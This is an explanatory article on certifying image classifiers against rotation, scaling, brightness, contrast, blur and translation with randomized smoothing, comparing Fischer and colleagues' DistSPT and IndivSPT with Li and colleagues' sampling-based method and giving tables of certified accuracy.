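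The blur also lowered the ImageNet network's clean accuracy from 38% to 32%, while the vignette alone left it at 38%.

Fischer and colleagues got larger errors when they tried bicubic interpolation, which averages sixteen pixels instead of four, even though Blu and colleagues treat cubic interpolation as a high-quality standard to match. To cover 99% of pictures, E had to rise from 0.55 to 1.10 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.35 to 2.50 for ImageNet. The method remained usable only on MNIST, where E rose from 0.45 to 0.5.

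### DistSPT: bounding the error on typical pictures

The proof needs a value for E, but the true error depends on the picture, the attacker's angle and the classifier's random angle. Fischer and colleagues' second defence, DistSPT, bounds this error for pictures from a given source and has two versions.

One version uses the same E for every picture. Fischer and colleagues took 1,000 training pictures and looked for the largest error that any attacker's angle could cause. To cover a continuous range of angles, they used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For angles between 10° and 11°, for example, it gives each pixel of the rotated picture a lowest and a highest possible value that hold across the whole range. They set E slightly above the largest error and tested it on 1,000 pictures with 8,000 random angles. For CIFAR-10, the test supports the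 claim that, for at least 99% of pictures, E = 0.55 holds for all but at most one in a thousand random angles.

The table shows the results for this version, whose base networks were trained on rotated pictures with pixel noise. The last three columns give the certified accuracy on 1,000 test pictures. At 0°, a picture counts if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly without abstaining.

| Dataset | E | Pictures covered by E | Angles per vote | Network, clean | 0° | 10° | 30° |
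|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 200 | 98% | 89% | 88% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 99% | 50 | 56% | 31% | 28% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 99% | 200 | 56% | 32% | 30% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 50 | 78% | 74% | 72% | 61% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 50 | 78% | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 75% | 50 | 38% | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 50 | 38% | 23% | 19% | 9% |
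| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 50 | 38% | 16% | 12% | 6% |

These are the corrected figures. Fischer and colleagues' paper first appeared at NeurIPS 2020 with different numbers for DistSPT and for IndivSPT, their third defence. Li and colleagues pointed out a bug in the code to Fischer and colleagues, who fixed it and reran the experiments.

The method works well on MNIST. Half of the certified radii were 57.2°, the largest radius that 200 votes can support, so all 200 rotated copies of each of those digits must have passed.

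On CIFAR-10, most of the accuracy is lost before any attack. An ordinary network classifies 91% of images correctly. Training for rotation and pixel noise lowers this to 56%, and the double vote lowers it to 31% or 32%. With 200 angles, extending the guarantee from 0° to 30° lowers accuracy by only another 7 points. The main cause of the loss is the pixel noise that absorbs the interpolation error, not the rotation itself.

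Results on the two ImageNet datasets support this reading. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with ten broad classes, so its images are just as large but easier to classify. With the same E, certified accuracy at 30° was 61% on the restricted set and 9% on the full one. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the base classifier's robustness to pixel noise, not image size. For E = 1.20 and pixel noise of 0.5, each inner vote needs a 99.2% majority, which is hard to reach with a thousand classes.

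The ImageNet rows also show a trade-off in the choice of E. Lowering E from 1.35 to 0.95 doubled certified accuracy at 30°, but then the bound may not hold for a quarter of pictures.

The guarantee is weaker in another way for both ImageNet datasets. A full search over the attacker's angles took too much computation on large pictures, so Fischer and colleagues tried ten random angles for each picture and took the largest error. As they acknowledge, the certificates then hold formally only against attackers who choose their angles at random, such as one who tries ten random rotations and keeps the worst. An attacker who searches for the angle with the largest interpolation error could cause an error above E. They write that a full search gives similar values, which makes a large gap unlikely, but the sampled maximum is still not a proven bound.

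The other version of DistSPT computes a separate E for each test picture. Most pictures have a smaller error than the worst ones in the training set, so the average E on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.34, and the classifier could use less pixel noise. Certified accuracy at 30° was 90% on MNIST with 200 angles, compared with 85% for the shared E, and 22% on CIFAR-10 with 50 angles, compared with 19%. On ImageNet it was 16% with 200 angles, again only against random attacks. Finding E took 50 to 80 seconds per picture, plus the time for the votes.

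The separate E helped much more with shifts by fractions of a pixel. For MNIST digits shifted by up to about 1.4 pixels, it raised certified accuracy from 49% to 85%.

Even so, two other methods score higher than DistSPT on CIFAR-10. For rotations up to 10°, Li and colleagues list 37% for DistSPT, 62.5% for a deterministic verifier and 70.6% for their own method, which covers the range of angles with sample points.

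### Why a received picture is harder to certify

The figures for DistSPT are distributional guarantees. A certified accuracy of 25% at 30° means that if an attacker rotates new pictures from the same source by up to 30°, the classifier should still get at least about a quarter of them right. A user can't tell from this figure whether a particular picture is one of them.

For pixel noise and brightness shifts, a user can find out by computing the radius R around the received picture x′, without seeing the original.

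The double vote can also start from the received picture. Suppose x′ = T_γ(x), and h labels a share p_A of the copies T_β(x′) as class A, each with a pixel radius of at least E. Each copy lies within E of T_{β+γ}(x), so h labels that picture A too. Class A therefore gets at least p_A of the original's votes when the angles are centred on γ. If |γ| < R, the Gaussian argument shows that A also wins when the angles are centred on zero, so the original and the received picture have the same label.

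The bound E is difficult to find because the error ε(β, γ, x) depends on the original picture x, which the defender doesn't have. The defender also doesn't know γ, and even rotating x′ back by −γ would not recover x, because it would blur the picture a second time.

One way out is to use DistSPT's shared E, assuming that the original was a typical picture. Fischer and colleagues did this with 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°. For 91 of them, they certified that the rotated digit had the same label as the original, and the label was correct. But the certificate depends on the original being one of the 99% of pictures that E covers, which nobody can check from the received picture.

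### IndivSPT: working back to every possible original

Fischer and colleagues' third defence, IndivSPT, removes that assumption. It computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each pixel of any original that could have produced the received picture, and then uses these ranges to bound the interpolation error for all such originals at once.

Their worked example uses a small picture rotated by an unknown angle between 23° and 26°. The centre of the picture is at (0, 0), and neighbouring pixels are two units apart, at odd coordinates. The received pixel at (5, 1) has a value of about 0.9, and the aim is to use it to find the possible values of the original's pixel at (3, 3).

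Turning the position (5, 1) back through every angle between 23° and 26° gives a short arc. Interval arithmetic encloses the arc in a box that runs from 4.06 to 4.21 horizontally and from 2.85 to 3.11 vertically. The received pixel's value came from somewhere in this box.

The box crosses the row of pixels at height 3. The source point may therefore lie in the square of four pixels above that row or in the square below it, and (3, 3) is a corner of both. Take the upper square. The point of the box furthest from (3, 3) is (4.21, 3.11), where bilinear interpolation gives (3, 3) a weight of

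((5 − 4.21)/2) × ((5 − 3.11)/2) ≈ 0.37.

The other three pixels share the remaining 0.63 of the weight. Their values are unknown, but no pixel can be brighter than 1, so they contribute at most 0.63 to the received value of 0.9. The pixel at (3, 3) must contribute at least the other 0.27, so its value is at least 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73. If the other three were black, its value would be 0.9/0.37, or about 2.4, but this upper limit does not narrow the range because no pixel can exceed 1.

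Using the furthest point is safe because it gives (3, 3) the least weight. The value at (3, 3) is then least constrained, so the resulting range contains the ranges for all other points in that part of the box.

The lower square gives a minimum of 0.72 by the same reasoning. Since the source point could be in either square, only the weaker limit is certain, so the value of (3, 3) must lie between 0.72 and 1. Other received pixels also depend on (3, 3), and each gives another range. The true value must lie in all of these ranges, so the algorithm keeps their overlap, which is 0.73 to 1.

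After doing this for every pixel, the algorithm can start again. In the first pass, it had to allow the three neighbours any value from 0 to 1. In the second, it can use their narrower ranges, which narrows the range for (3, 3). Fischer and colleagues repeated this ten times. In a test on 20 MNIST digits, the first few repetitions reduced the error bound a great deal, and later ones reduced it only slightly more.

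Rotations of up to 10° in either direction cover too wide a range for a single calculation, so Fischer and colleagues split the range into short intervals and compute the possible originals for each one. Often the ranges of values for some pixel don't overlap. This means no original could have produced the received picture at those angles, and the algorithm can discard the interval. For the remaining intervals, it uses interval arithmetic again to bound the interpolation error over all possible originals and angles.

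### What IndivSPT certified

Fischer and colleagues tested IndivSPT on 1,000 MNIST digits, with three attacked copies of each. For every copy, the attacker tried 100 random rotations of up to 10° and kept the one that most misled the base classifier. The researchers fixed E at 0.45 and checked it for each picture with 500 random angles. The smoothed classifier labelled 82% of the attacked digits correctly. For 81%, they could certify that the attacked digit had the same label as its unseen original.

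The test is less demanding than those for DistSPT because it covers only 10°. When the random angles have a standard deviation of 30°, a radius of 10° requires p_A − ρ to be only 0.63, so more than a third of the rotated copies could fail. Bounding the error took a quarter of a second per picture, and the votes took 25 seconds.

Shifts of up to one pixel were harder. On 100 digits, again with three attacked copies each, the classifier labelled 75% correctly and certified 59%. Bounding the error took 14 seconds because fewer of the attacker's possible shifts could be ruled out.

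IndivSPT relies on the vignette and the blur even more than DistSPT does. The received picture doesn't show the parts of the original that the rotation pushed out of the frame, so without the vignette those pixels could have any value from 0 to 1. IndivSPT therefore needs the vignette even on MNIST, where DistSPT could do without it. Without the blur, the share of certified digits fell to 11%.

These percentages can't be compared directly with certified accuracy elsewhere. Li and colleagues leave IndivSPT out of their comparison because it starts from a picture that may already be rotated and certifies that this picture's label matches the original's. Their own certificates, and those counted in DistSPT's accuracy figures, start from the clean picture and guarantee that no rotation in the range changes its label.

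IndivSPT fails on ImageNet. The ranges for some pixels stay so wide that the estimate of E is around 40, while Fischer and colleagues put the most they could handle at about 2. Even if 99% of the inner votes agreed, tolerating an error of 40 would require pixel noise with a standard deviation of 17, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Yet a person can still easily recognise the reconstructed photographs. The estimate is so large because the proof must assume that every uncertain pixel takes its worst possible value at the same time, and a large photograph has many thousands of such pixels.

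## Can a whole range of angles be certified from sample points?

The double vote runs into problems with photographs because the classifier rotates a picture that the attacker has already rotated, and each rotation resamples it. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues instead use a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and counts votes, exactly as in Cohen and colleagues' method. They account for rotation only when they prove the certificate.

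As the angle goes from −30° to 30°, the rotated picture traces a curve through the space of possible pictures. The pixel certificate for the original covers a small ball around one point of this curve, and the curve soon leaves the ball. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the clean picture by N evenly spaced angles and compute the certified pixel radius around each result. If all N pictures get the same label and their balls cover the whole curve, the label is certified at every angle in the range, including those between the samples.

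### Differentially resolvable transformations

Li and colleagues call a transformation φ differentially resolvable if a resolvable transformation ψ links its outputs at any two parameters α and β:

φ(x, α) = ψ(φ(x, β), δ),

where δ can depend on x, α and β. For rotation and scaling, they let ψ add a pixel difference, so δ is just φ(x, α) − φ(x, β). With this choice every transformation fits the definition, since any two pictures of the same size differ by some δ. The method is useful only if δ is small when α and β are close, and for rotation it is, because pixel values change gradually with the angle.

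Let S be the range of angles to certify and α₁, …, α_N the sampled angles. The proof depends on the quantity

M_S = max over α in S of min over i of ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, α_i)‖₂.

M_S is the largest distance, over all angles in the range, from a rotated picture to the nearest sampled one. Let R be the smallest of the N certified pixel radii. If M_S < R, then whatever angle the attacker picks, the rotated picture lies within the certified radius of a sampled picture and gets that picture's label. The original is the rotation by 0°, so it gets the same label.

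Li and colleagues call M_S the maximum interpolation error, which is easy to confuse with the interpolation error of Fischer and colleagues. The latter is the difference between a picture rotated twice and one rotated once by the total angle, so it would be zero if interpolation were perfect. M_S measures the difference between two single rotations of the clean picture by slightly different angles, which would remain even with perfect interpolation.

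In practice, a defender can make M_S as small as they like by sampling more angles. Similarly, shifting the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 once by a hundredth of a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.99, 0.01, 0, which is only 0.014 away from the original row. But sampling more angles does not change the error of 0.61 from shifting that row twice by half a pixel.

### Bounding the error between samples

M_S is a maximum over infinitely many angles, so a computer can't find it by checking each one. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound in two stages.

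The N sampled angles divide the range from a to b into N − 1 intervals. For an angle α between α_i and α_{i+1}, let

g_i(α) = ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, α_i)‖₂²

be the squared distance to the sampled picture at the lower end, and g_{i+1}(α) the squared distance to the one at the upper end. The aim is to find a number M_i that the smaller of the two never exceeds anywhere in the interval. If M is the largest of these numbers, then √M is at least M_S.

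The second stage places n evenly spaced angles γ₁, …, γ_n in each interval, including its ends, and calculates g_i and g_{i+1} at each of them. To bound both functions between neighbouring angles, the proof uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast they can change per unit of angle. If g_i equals u and v at the ends of a gap of width h, it is at most (u + v)/2 + Lh/2 in between, because it can rise from either end at a rate of at most L.

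The published formula is

M_i = ½ max_j min{g_i(γ_j) + g_i(γ_{j+1}), g_{i+1}(γ_j) + g_{i+1}(γ_{j+1})} + L(b − a)/((N − 1)(n − 1)).

The fraction (b − a)/((N − 1)(n − 1)) is the gap width h, so the formula adds Lh, although Lh/2 is enough by the argument above.

Each of the N angles takes far more computation than the angles in between, because the network has to classify up to 10,000 noisy copies for each vote. At the angles in between, the computer only rotates the picture and compares pixels. With N = 556 and n = 200, there are about 111,000 rotations but only 556 votes. Li and colleagues point out that without the second stage, the same precision would take a vote at all N × n angles, or over a billion network calls for one small picture. The bound also doesn't depend on the network, so they can compute it once for each test picture and reuse it for any classifier.

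### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

A pixel d pixels from the centre of the rotated picture takes its value from a source point in the original. As the angle changes, the source point moves along a circle of radius d, so it travels d pixels per radian. Under bilinear interpolation, the value changes by at most √2·c per pixel travelled, where the local contrast c is the difference between the brightest and darkest of the four pixels around the source point. The value therefore changes by at most √2·d·c per radian.

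Since g_i adds up squared differences, its rate of change also depends on the size of the differences themselves. Li and colleagues bound each of these by m, the brightest value near the source point's path. Their constant for rotation is

L = max over intervals of the sum of 2·d·c·m over all pixels and colour channels.

Pictures with strong contrast far from the centre are therefore the hardest to certify. The argument above gives 2√2 instead of 2. Li and colleagues' proof omits a factor, but the doubled gap term in the formula for M_i more than compensates for it, so the bound still holds.

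The constant exists only if pixel values change without jumps. When a square picture turns inside its frame, a pixel near a corner can jump from a colour to black as its source point leaves the picture. Li and colleagues therefore apply the same circular vignette as Fischer and colleagues, but they don't need the blur. The classifier blacks out the corners of every picture it receives, so the certificate doesn't depend on whether the attacker fills them with black or with real scenery, as a tilted camera would.

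For scaling by a factor α, the source point moves by d/α² pixels per unit of α, so the constant is a sum of terms √2·d·c·m/a², where a is the smallest factor in the range. Scaling does cause jumps, because as a picture shrinks, the black border moves inwards and one row or column after another turns black. The number of jumps is at most the picture's width plus its height. With enough samples, no interval contains more than one jump, and Li and colleagues bound the error on each side of it separately.

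### How many votes a given error requires

The bound on M_S determines how lopsided the vote must be. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), which looks back on ten years of networks designed for certification, describes the pixel certificate as a Lipschitz bound: Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of pixel distance. At a distance √M from a sampled picture, the top class therefore keeps its majority if

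p_A > Φ(√M/σ).

For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used N = 556 sampled angles, one every 0.036°. No angle is more than 0.018° from a sample, and rotating the image by that much moves its edge by about a two-hundredth of a pixel. With n = 200, the bound √M averaged 0.131. At each of the 556 angles, the top class therefore needs more than 99.6% of the votes if the pixel noise has σ = 0.05, or 86% if σ = 0.12.

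The table compares this setting with finer and coarser ones. The certified accuracies also account for brightness changes of up to 10% by the attacker, which raise the required vote shares only slightly. "Unreachable" means even 10,000 unanimous votes would not be enough for a picture with the average √M.

| N | n | Average √M | p_A needed, σ = 0.05 | Certified, σ = 0.05 | p_A needed, σ = 0.12 | Certified, σ = 0.12 |
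|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 84% | 70.2% | 66% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 99.6% | 42.0% | 86% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | unreachable | 1.2% | 99.6% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | unreachable | 0.0% | unreachable | 3.4% |

Raising n from 200 to 2,000 increases certified accuracy with σ = 0.05 from 42.0% to 70.2%, although the network and the sampled angles stay the same. The finer sampling shows that the error was already smaller than the coarser sampling indicated. It also lets the defender use less noise, which leaves the network more detail. Li and colleagues publish 70.2% as their main result for this combination, so their best CIFAR-10 results appear to depend on the finer setting.

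Even the finer bound is loose. The gap term shrinks in proportion to 1/(n − 1), and extrapolating from the first two rows puts the actual M_S at roughly 0.03. Much of the excess comes from m, because the proof allows a pixel's value to differ between neighbouring angles by as much as its full brightness, although over 0.036° it can change by at most about 0.014. Using that limit in the proof would make L at least fifty times smaller, and n = 200 would then give a tighter bound than n = 2,000 does now.

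### Progressive sampling

Voting on 10,000 noisy copies at each of 556 angles takes 5.56 million network calls. Li and colleagues reduce this number with progressive sampling, which uses two shortcuts. The proof requires only that each radius exceed √M, so the exact radius doesn't matter. And if one angle fails, the picture can't be certified, so they can skip the rest.

The procedure goes through the angles in order. At each one, it runs the network on batches of noisy copies, updating the lower bound on p_A after each batch, until σΦ⁻¹(p_A) exceeds √M. If the bound is still too low after 10,000 copies, the procedure stops without certifying the picture.

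How much this saves depends on √M. If the top class needs 84% of the votes, one batch of 256 copies is enough as long as no more than about 15 are classified differently. If it needs 99.6%, about 3,000 copies are needed even when all of them are assigned to the top class. Spending longer on the error bound can therefore save time overall. With σ = 0.05, raising n from 200 to 2,000 added about 20 seconds of pixel arithmetic per image but cut the average certification time from 490 seconds to 62.

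Checking the count after every batch gives a bad angle about 40 chances to pass by luck in this setting. Li and colleagues don't correct for this directly, but they divide the allowed failure probability of 0.001 by the number of angles. This is stricter than necessary, because a false certificate requires every bad angle to pass. The extra strictness more than compensates for the repeated checks.

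### Certified accuracy for rotation and scaling

The base networks have to recognise rotated pictures themselves, since the vote is taken only over copies with added pixel noise. Li and colleagues trained them on randomly rotated pictures with added noise, and penalised them for giving different answers on different noisy copies of the same picture. For ImageNet, they started from a network that other researchers had trained to withstand Gaussian noise, and trained it for two more passes through the data.

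The last column of the table shows how the smoothed classifier did against the strongest of three attacks, each of which tried 100 starting angles or scaling factors.

| Transformation | Dataset | Range | Pixel noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | MNIST | ±50° | 0.12 | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 0.05 | 70.6% | 76.4% |
| | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 0.05 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
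| | ImageNet | ±30° | 0.5 | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| Scaling | MNIST | ±30% | 0.12 | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | 0.12 | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| | ImageNet | ±30% | 0.5 | 26.4% | 36.4% |

ImageNet needs ten times as much noise as CIFAR-10 for rotation. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels, so the same small rotation moves its edge seven times as many pixels, and neighbouring samples lie further apart in pixel distance. When Li and colleagues halved the noise from σ = 0.5 to 0.25, certified accuracy for rotation fell from 30.4% to 9.8%, most likely because the pixel radii were too small to cover the gaps between samples. Doubling the noise to σ = 1 also lowered certified accuracy, to 20.0%, because the network recognised fewer of the pictures.

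A better proof could raise the ImageNet rotation figure by at most 7 percentage points, since the attacks brought that classifier's accuracy down to 37.8%. Most of the accuracy loss occurs before any attack, because with σ = 0.5 the smoothed classifier gets only 46.2% of clean pictures right. As with DistSPT, the main limit is how accurately the network classifies images with pixel noise. Li and colleagues did little to tune their training and expect better training to improve the results.

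Unlike noise on the angle, pixel noise does not limit the range of angles that can be certified. A wider range only requires more samples, provided the network still recognises the rotated picture. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotations of up to 35°, and its certified accuracy was still 57.6% for ±40°, 48.2% for ±50° and 37.4% for ±60°.

### Comparison with DistSPT

For rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10, DistSPT certified 19% to 25% of images, depending on the version and the number of votes, while Li and colleagues' method certified 63.6%. On ImageNet, DistSPT certified 16% and Li and colleagues' method 30.4%.

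Much of the difference on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the noise. Fischer and colleagues needed pixel noise with σ = 0.3 to cover an error of about half a unit that they could not reduce by sampling. Li and colleagues cut their error to about a tenth of that, so σ = 0.05 was enough. The two groups also trained their networks differently, so the proof may not explain the whole gap.

The ImageNet figures also apply to different attackers. DistSPT's 16% holds only against random rotations, whereas Li and colleagues' 30.4% holds for every angle between −30° and 30°, even if the attacker knows the network and searches for the worst angle, because √M is a proven bound over the whole range.

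### Later work

The test only compares R with √M, so a larger proven pixel radius can replace R without changing the rest of the argument. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers one candidate, a new radius derived from the classifier's local Lipschitz constant, and also tightens the confidence intervals for the vote. It describes such local estimates as crucial for tighter certificates. The paper addresses pixel noise, so how much it would help with rotation is an open question.

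*COMMIT* (2024) extends certification from sampled intervals to object detectors that combine several sensors. In its experiments, sparse sampling certified almost the same share of detections as dense sampling, whereas on CIFAR-10, using a tenth of the angles destroyed the certificate. The two results are consistent because finer sampling helps only while √M is close to R or above it, and *COMMIT* used much more noise (σ = 0.25 and 0.5), which allows larger radii. More noise sometimes made the detectors worse under small rotations, but it made them more robust to large ones.

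A harder limitation is that each new transformation needs its own Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues derived it by hand for rotation and scaling, where the path of the source point has a simple formula. *GSmooth* (2022) criticises their method and that of Fischer and colleagues for handling only simple transformations because they rely on resolvable ones. That explanation is not quite right for rotation, which isn't resolvable when combined with interpolation, but Li and colleagues' method does depend on having a formula to differentiate.

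### What the certificate gives for a picture that is already rotated

Li and colleagues' certificate, like DistSPT's, covers a range of angles around a clean picture, so the 63.6% on CIFAR-10 is a distributional guarantee.

A user who receives a picture x′ wants to know whether the unseen original has the same label. Running the same procedure on x′ would show only that rotating x′ further, by any angle in the range, does not change its label. The result does not cover the original, because rotating x′ back gives only a blurred copy of it. Fischer and colleagues therefore list an early version of Li and colleagues' method among those that give a distributional guarantee but no individual one.

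On CIFAR-10, the pixel radius R is too small to cover the blur too. It would have to exceed √M plus the distance between the blurred copy and the original. With σ = 0.05 and 10,000 votes per angle, R can be at most about 0.15. Fischer and colleagues measured errors of up to 2.66 from rotating twice, for pictures with blacked-out corners and no added blur.

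## What changes when several transformations are combined?

A photograph taken at dusk is darker than one taken at noon, has less contrast and may be blurred. An attacker can also combine changes, which does more damage than any one change alone. Li and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network classified 18.4% of images correctly under worst-case brightness shifts of up to 0.4, but none when the attacker could also raise or lower the contrast by up to 40%.

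Separate certificates for brightness and contrast do not rule out this attack. Each covers only the pictures that its own transformation can produce, and a picture with both changes is usually in neither set. A defender also cannot apply the certificates one after the other. In the earlier brightness example, the top class had 90% of the votes, which certified the prediction for shifts of up to 0.51. After a shift of 0.5, that class may have only 51% of the votes, and a slight change in contrast could then change the prediction.

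The two changes draw on a shared budget. If both are additive, with Gaussian noise of widths σ₁ and σ₂, the label is safe when

√((a₁/σ₁)² + (a₂/σ₂)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where a₁ and a₂ are the sizes of the changes. The safe combinations fill an ellipse, so an attacker who uses 80% of one radius has 60% of the other left before the guarantee runs out.

### Brightness with contrast

Li and colleagues write this combination as φ(x, (k, b)) = e^k(x + b). It adds b to every pixel value and then multiplies by e^k. If the attacker applies (k₁, b₁) and the classifier then applies (k₂, b₂), the result is

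e^(k₂)(e^(k₁)(x + b₁) + b₂) = e^(k₁+k₂)(x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂).

Changing contrast and brightness twice is equivalent to changing them once with suitable parameters, so the combination is resolvable. The contrast parameters add up, but the brightness parameters do not, because the attacker's contrast change rescales the classifier's brightness shift. If the attacker has doubled the contrast, a later shift of 0.2 has the same effect as a shift of 0.1 before the doubling.

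Order matters for the same reason. Adding 0.1 to a pixel at 0.3 and then doubling gives 0.8, while doubling first gives 0.7. Either order can produce the same pictures, but with different parameters. Li and colleagues' proof uses e^k(x + b), but their experiments state the ranges for (1 + c)x + b. For example, lowering contrast by 40% and then adding 0.4 gives 0.6x + 0.4, which in the proof's form has k = ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 and b = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67.

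Let the classifier's noise have width σ for contrast and τ for brightness. The attack moves the centre of this noise from (0, 0) to (k, b), as in the basic proof, and also changes the width of the brightness noise from τ to e^(−k)τ. Li and colleagues handle these effects separately, using a bridging distribution that has the new width but is still centred on zero.

They start with the change of width. If the attacker lowers the contrast, the brightness noise gets wider, and extreme brightness shifts gain weight. The worst base classifier then returns the top class only for a middle band of shifts. If p_A is the original vote share, the share under the wider noise is at least

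p̃_A = 2Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2)) − 1.

If the attacker raises the contrast, the noise gets narrower, and the worst-case classifier returns the top class only for extreme shifts. The bound is then 2(1 − Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A/2))).

After this step, only the move of the centre is left, and the Gaussian argument applies. With p̃_B = 1 − p̃_A, the label is safe if

√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃_A).

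For 0.6x + 0.4 with σ = τ = 0.4, the left side is √(1.28² + 1²), or 1.62. The top class therefore needs 94.8% of the votes under the bridging distribution. Working back through the change of width, it needs 99.9% of the votes that the classifier actually counts. The same calculation gives very different requirements for other changes:

| Change to the picture | Needed under the bridging distribution | Needed in the actual vote |
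|---|---|---|
| x + 0.4 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1.4x + 0.4 | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| 0.6x | 89.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.6x + 0.4 | 94.8% | 99.9% |

Lowering the contrast weakens the guarantee because it widens the brightness noise from 0.4 to 0.67. A few wrong votes on very dark or very bright copies can then count for much more.

To certify a whole range of k and b, Li and colleagues replace e^(−k) with the smaller of e^(−k) and 1. The test then becomes stricter as either change grows, so they can cover every combination in between by checking the largest brightness shift at the two extremes of contrast.

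On ImageNet, 63.6% of pictures were certified for contrast changes of up to 40%, and 61.4% when brightness could also shift by up to 0.4. This small drop is consistent with the table, where adding brightness to the hardest contrast change raises the required share only from 99.4% to 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, 82.4% were certified for the same combined range.

The bound is probably somewhat pessimistic. It assumes that the base classifier is the worst possible one for both the change of width and the move, but the worst classifier for one is not the worst for the other. Under the strongest attacks, the smoothed ImageNet classifier still got 68.4% right, so a better proof could add at most seven points.

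### Adding blur and translation

Li and colleagues also certify blur, translation, brightness and contrast together. Blur and translation parameters add as before, and the brightness shift is still the only parameter that is rescaled. The order of blurring and changing brightness or contrast doesn't matter, because blur is a weighted average whose weights sum to one. Translation can also be applied at any point, if we ignore the pixels lost at the mirrored edges.

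Let α be the squared blur radius, m the mean of the exponential blur noise, t the length of the shift in pixels and s the width of the translation noise. The label is safe if

1 − p̃_A < e^(−α/m) · (1 − Φ(D)), where D² = (k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))² + (t/s)².

The left side is the share of votes against the top class. The three Gaussian parameters are combined in D, so a larger change in one leaves less room for changes in the others. Blur multiplies the maximum share of opposing votes that D allows by e^(−α/m).

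For ImageNet, the ranges covered blur with a squared radius of up to 10, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%. With the published noise levels, the blur alone would require 93.2% of the votes, the other three changes together would require 90.3%, and all four together require 99.5%.

Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet pictures for this combination, compared with 51.6% for blur alone and 50.0% for translation alone, even though every range was narrower in the combined test. On CIFAR-10, they certified 58.2% of pictures for a squared blur radius of up to 1, shifts of up to 5 pixels, and changes of up to 10% in brightness and contrast.

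Part of the loss comes from the network, since the smoothed ImageNet classifier got only 61.6% of clean pictures right. Only 32.8% of pictures had a certificate, while 47.4% survived the strongest attacks. That gap is 14.6 points, compared with one point for blur alone. The proof may be looser for the combination, or the attacks may have searched its five parameters less thoroughly than they searched blur's one.

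### Rotation or scaling with brightness

Rotation and scaling need a different approach because they aren't resolvable. Li and colleagues sample the angle or scaling factor as before, and smooth over pixel noise and a random brightness shift together. With pixel noise of width σ, brightness noise of width σ_b and shifts of up to b₀, the test R > M_S becomes

R > √(M_S² + (σb₀/σ_b)²).

The brightness term requires no extra sample points, and the bound on M_S carries over from rotation alone.

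The attacker may also add any pixel change with an ℓ2 norm of up to r. This change represents small inaccuracies in carrying out the transformation. M_S then becomes M_S + r. The two terms add directly because both are pixel differences and may point in the same direction.

The next table shows how certified accuracy changes as the attacker gains options, and how an ordinary network did under the strongest attack. Each row that starts with a plus sign adds to the attacker's options in the row above.

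| Attacker's options | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, ordinary network attacked | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, ordinary network attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 21.4% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| + brightness ±0.2 | 61.4% | 9.0% | 26.8% | 21.2% |
| + ℓ2 change of 0.05 | 55.2% | 0.4% | 26.6% | 14.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 51.2% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| + brightness ±0.3 | 54.2% | 11.6% | 23.4% | 8.8% |
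| + ℓ2 change of 0.05 | 51.2% | 2.6% | 22.6% | 4.8% |

On ImageNet, the ordinary network's accuracy under attack was higher than the certified accuracy when the attacker could only rotate or only scale the image, but lower when the attacker could also change the brightness.

The ℓ2 change of 0.05 lowers the rotation result by six points on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet. The change equals a full standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 classifier's pixel noise (σ = 0.05), but only a tenth of one for the ImageNet classifier (σ = 0.5).

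An allowance of 0.05 is also too small to cover many inaccuracies that occur in practice. For example, rounding an image to 256 levels per colour typically changes it by about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 on ImageNet.

The order matters when scaling is combined with a brightness change. The proof covers an attacker who scales the picture first and then changes its brightness. Shrinking the picture leaves a black border, which a later brightness shift turns grey. If the attacker brightens first, the border stays black, and the certificate does not cover the resulting picture.

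### Following the attack along a path

Each of these conditions needed its own derivation. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) replaces these derivations with a numerical procedure that works for any resolvable combination of transformations.

Korzh and colleagues follow the attack along a path from no change to the parameter β, and at each point they bound how fast the share of wrong votes can grow. This share grows fastest when the base classifier mislabels the random transformations whose probability increases fastest as the attack proceeds. To compute the bound, they draw many random transformations, sort them by this rate of increase, and add up the rates from the top until the transformations counted make up the current share of wrong votes.

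This limit depends on the share of wrong votes, w, and on the position along the path. They bound it by a product u(w) · v(β), which lets them separate the two. Let F(w) be the integral of 1/u(w), and G(β) the integral of v along the path. If the correct class starts with a share h of the votes, the label is safe when

G(β) < F(1/2) − F(1 − h).

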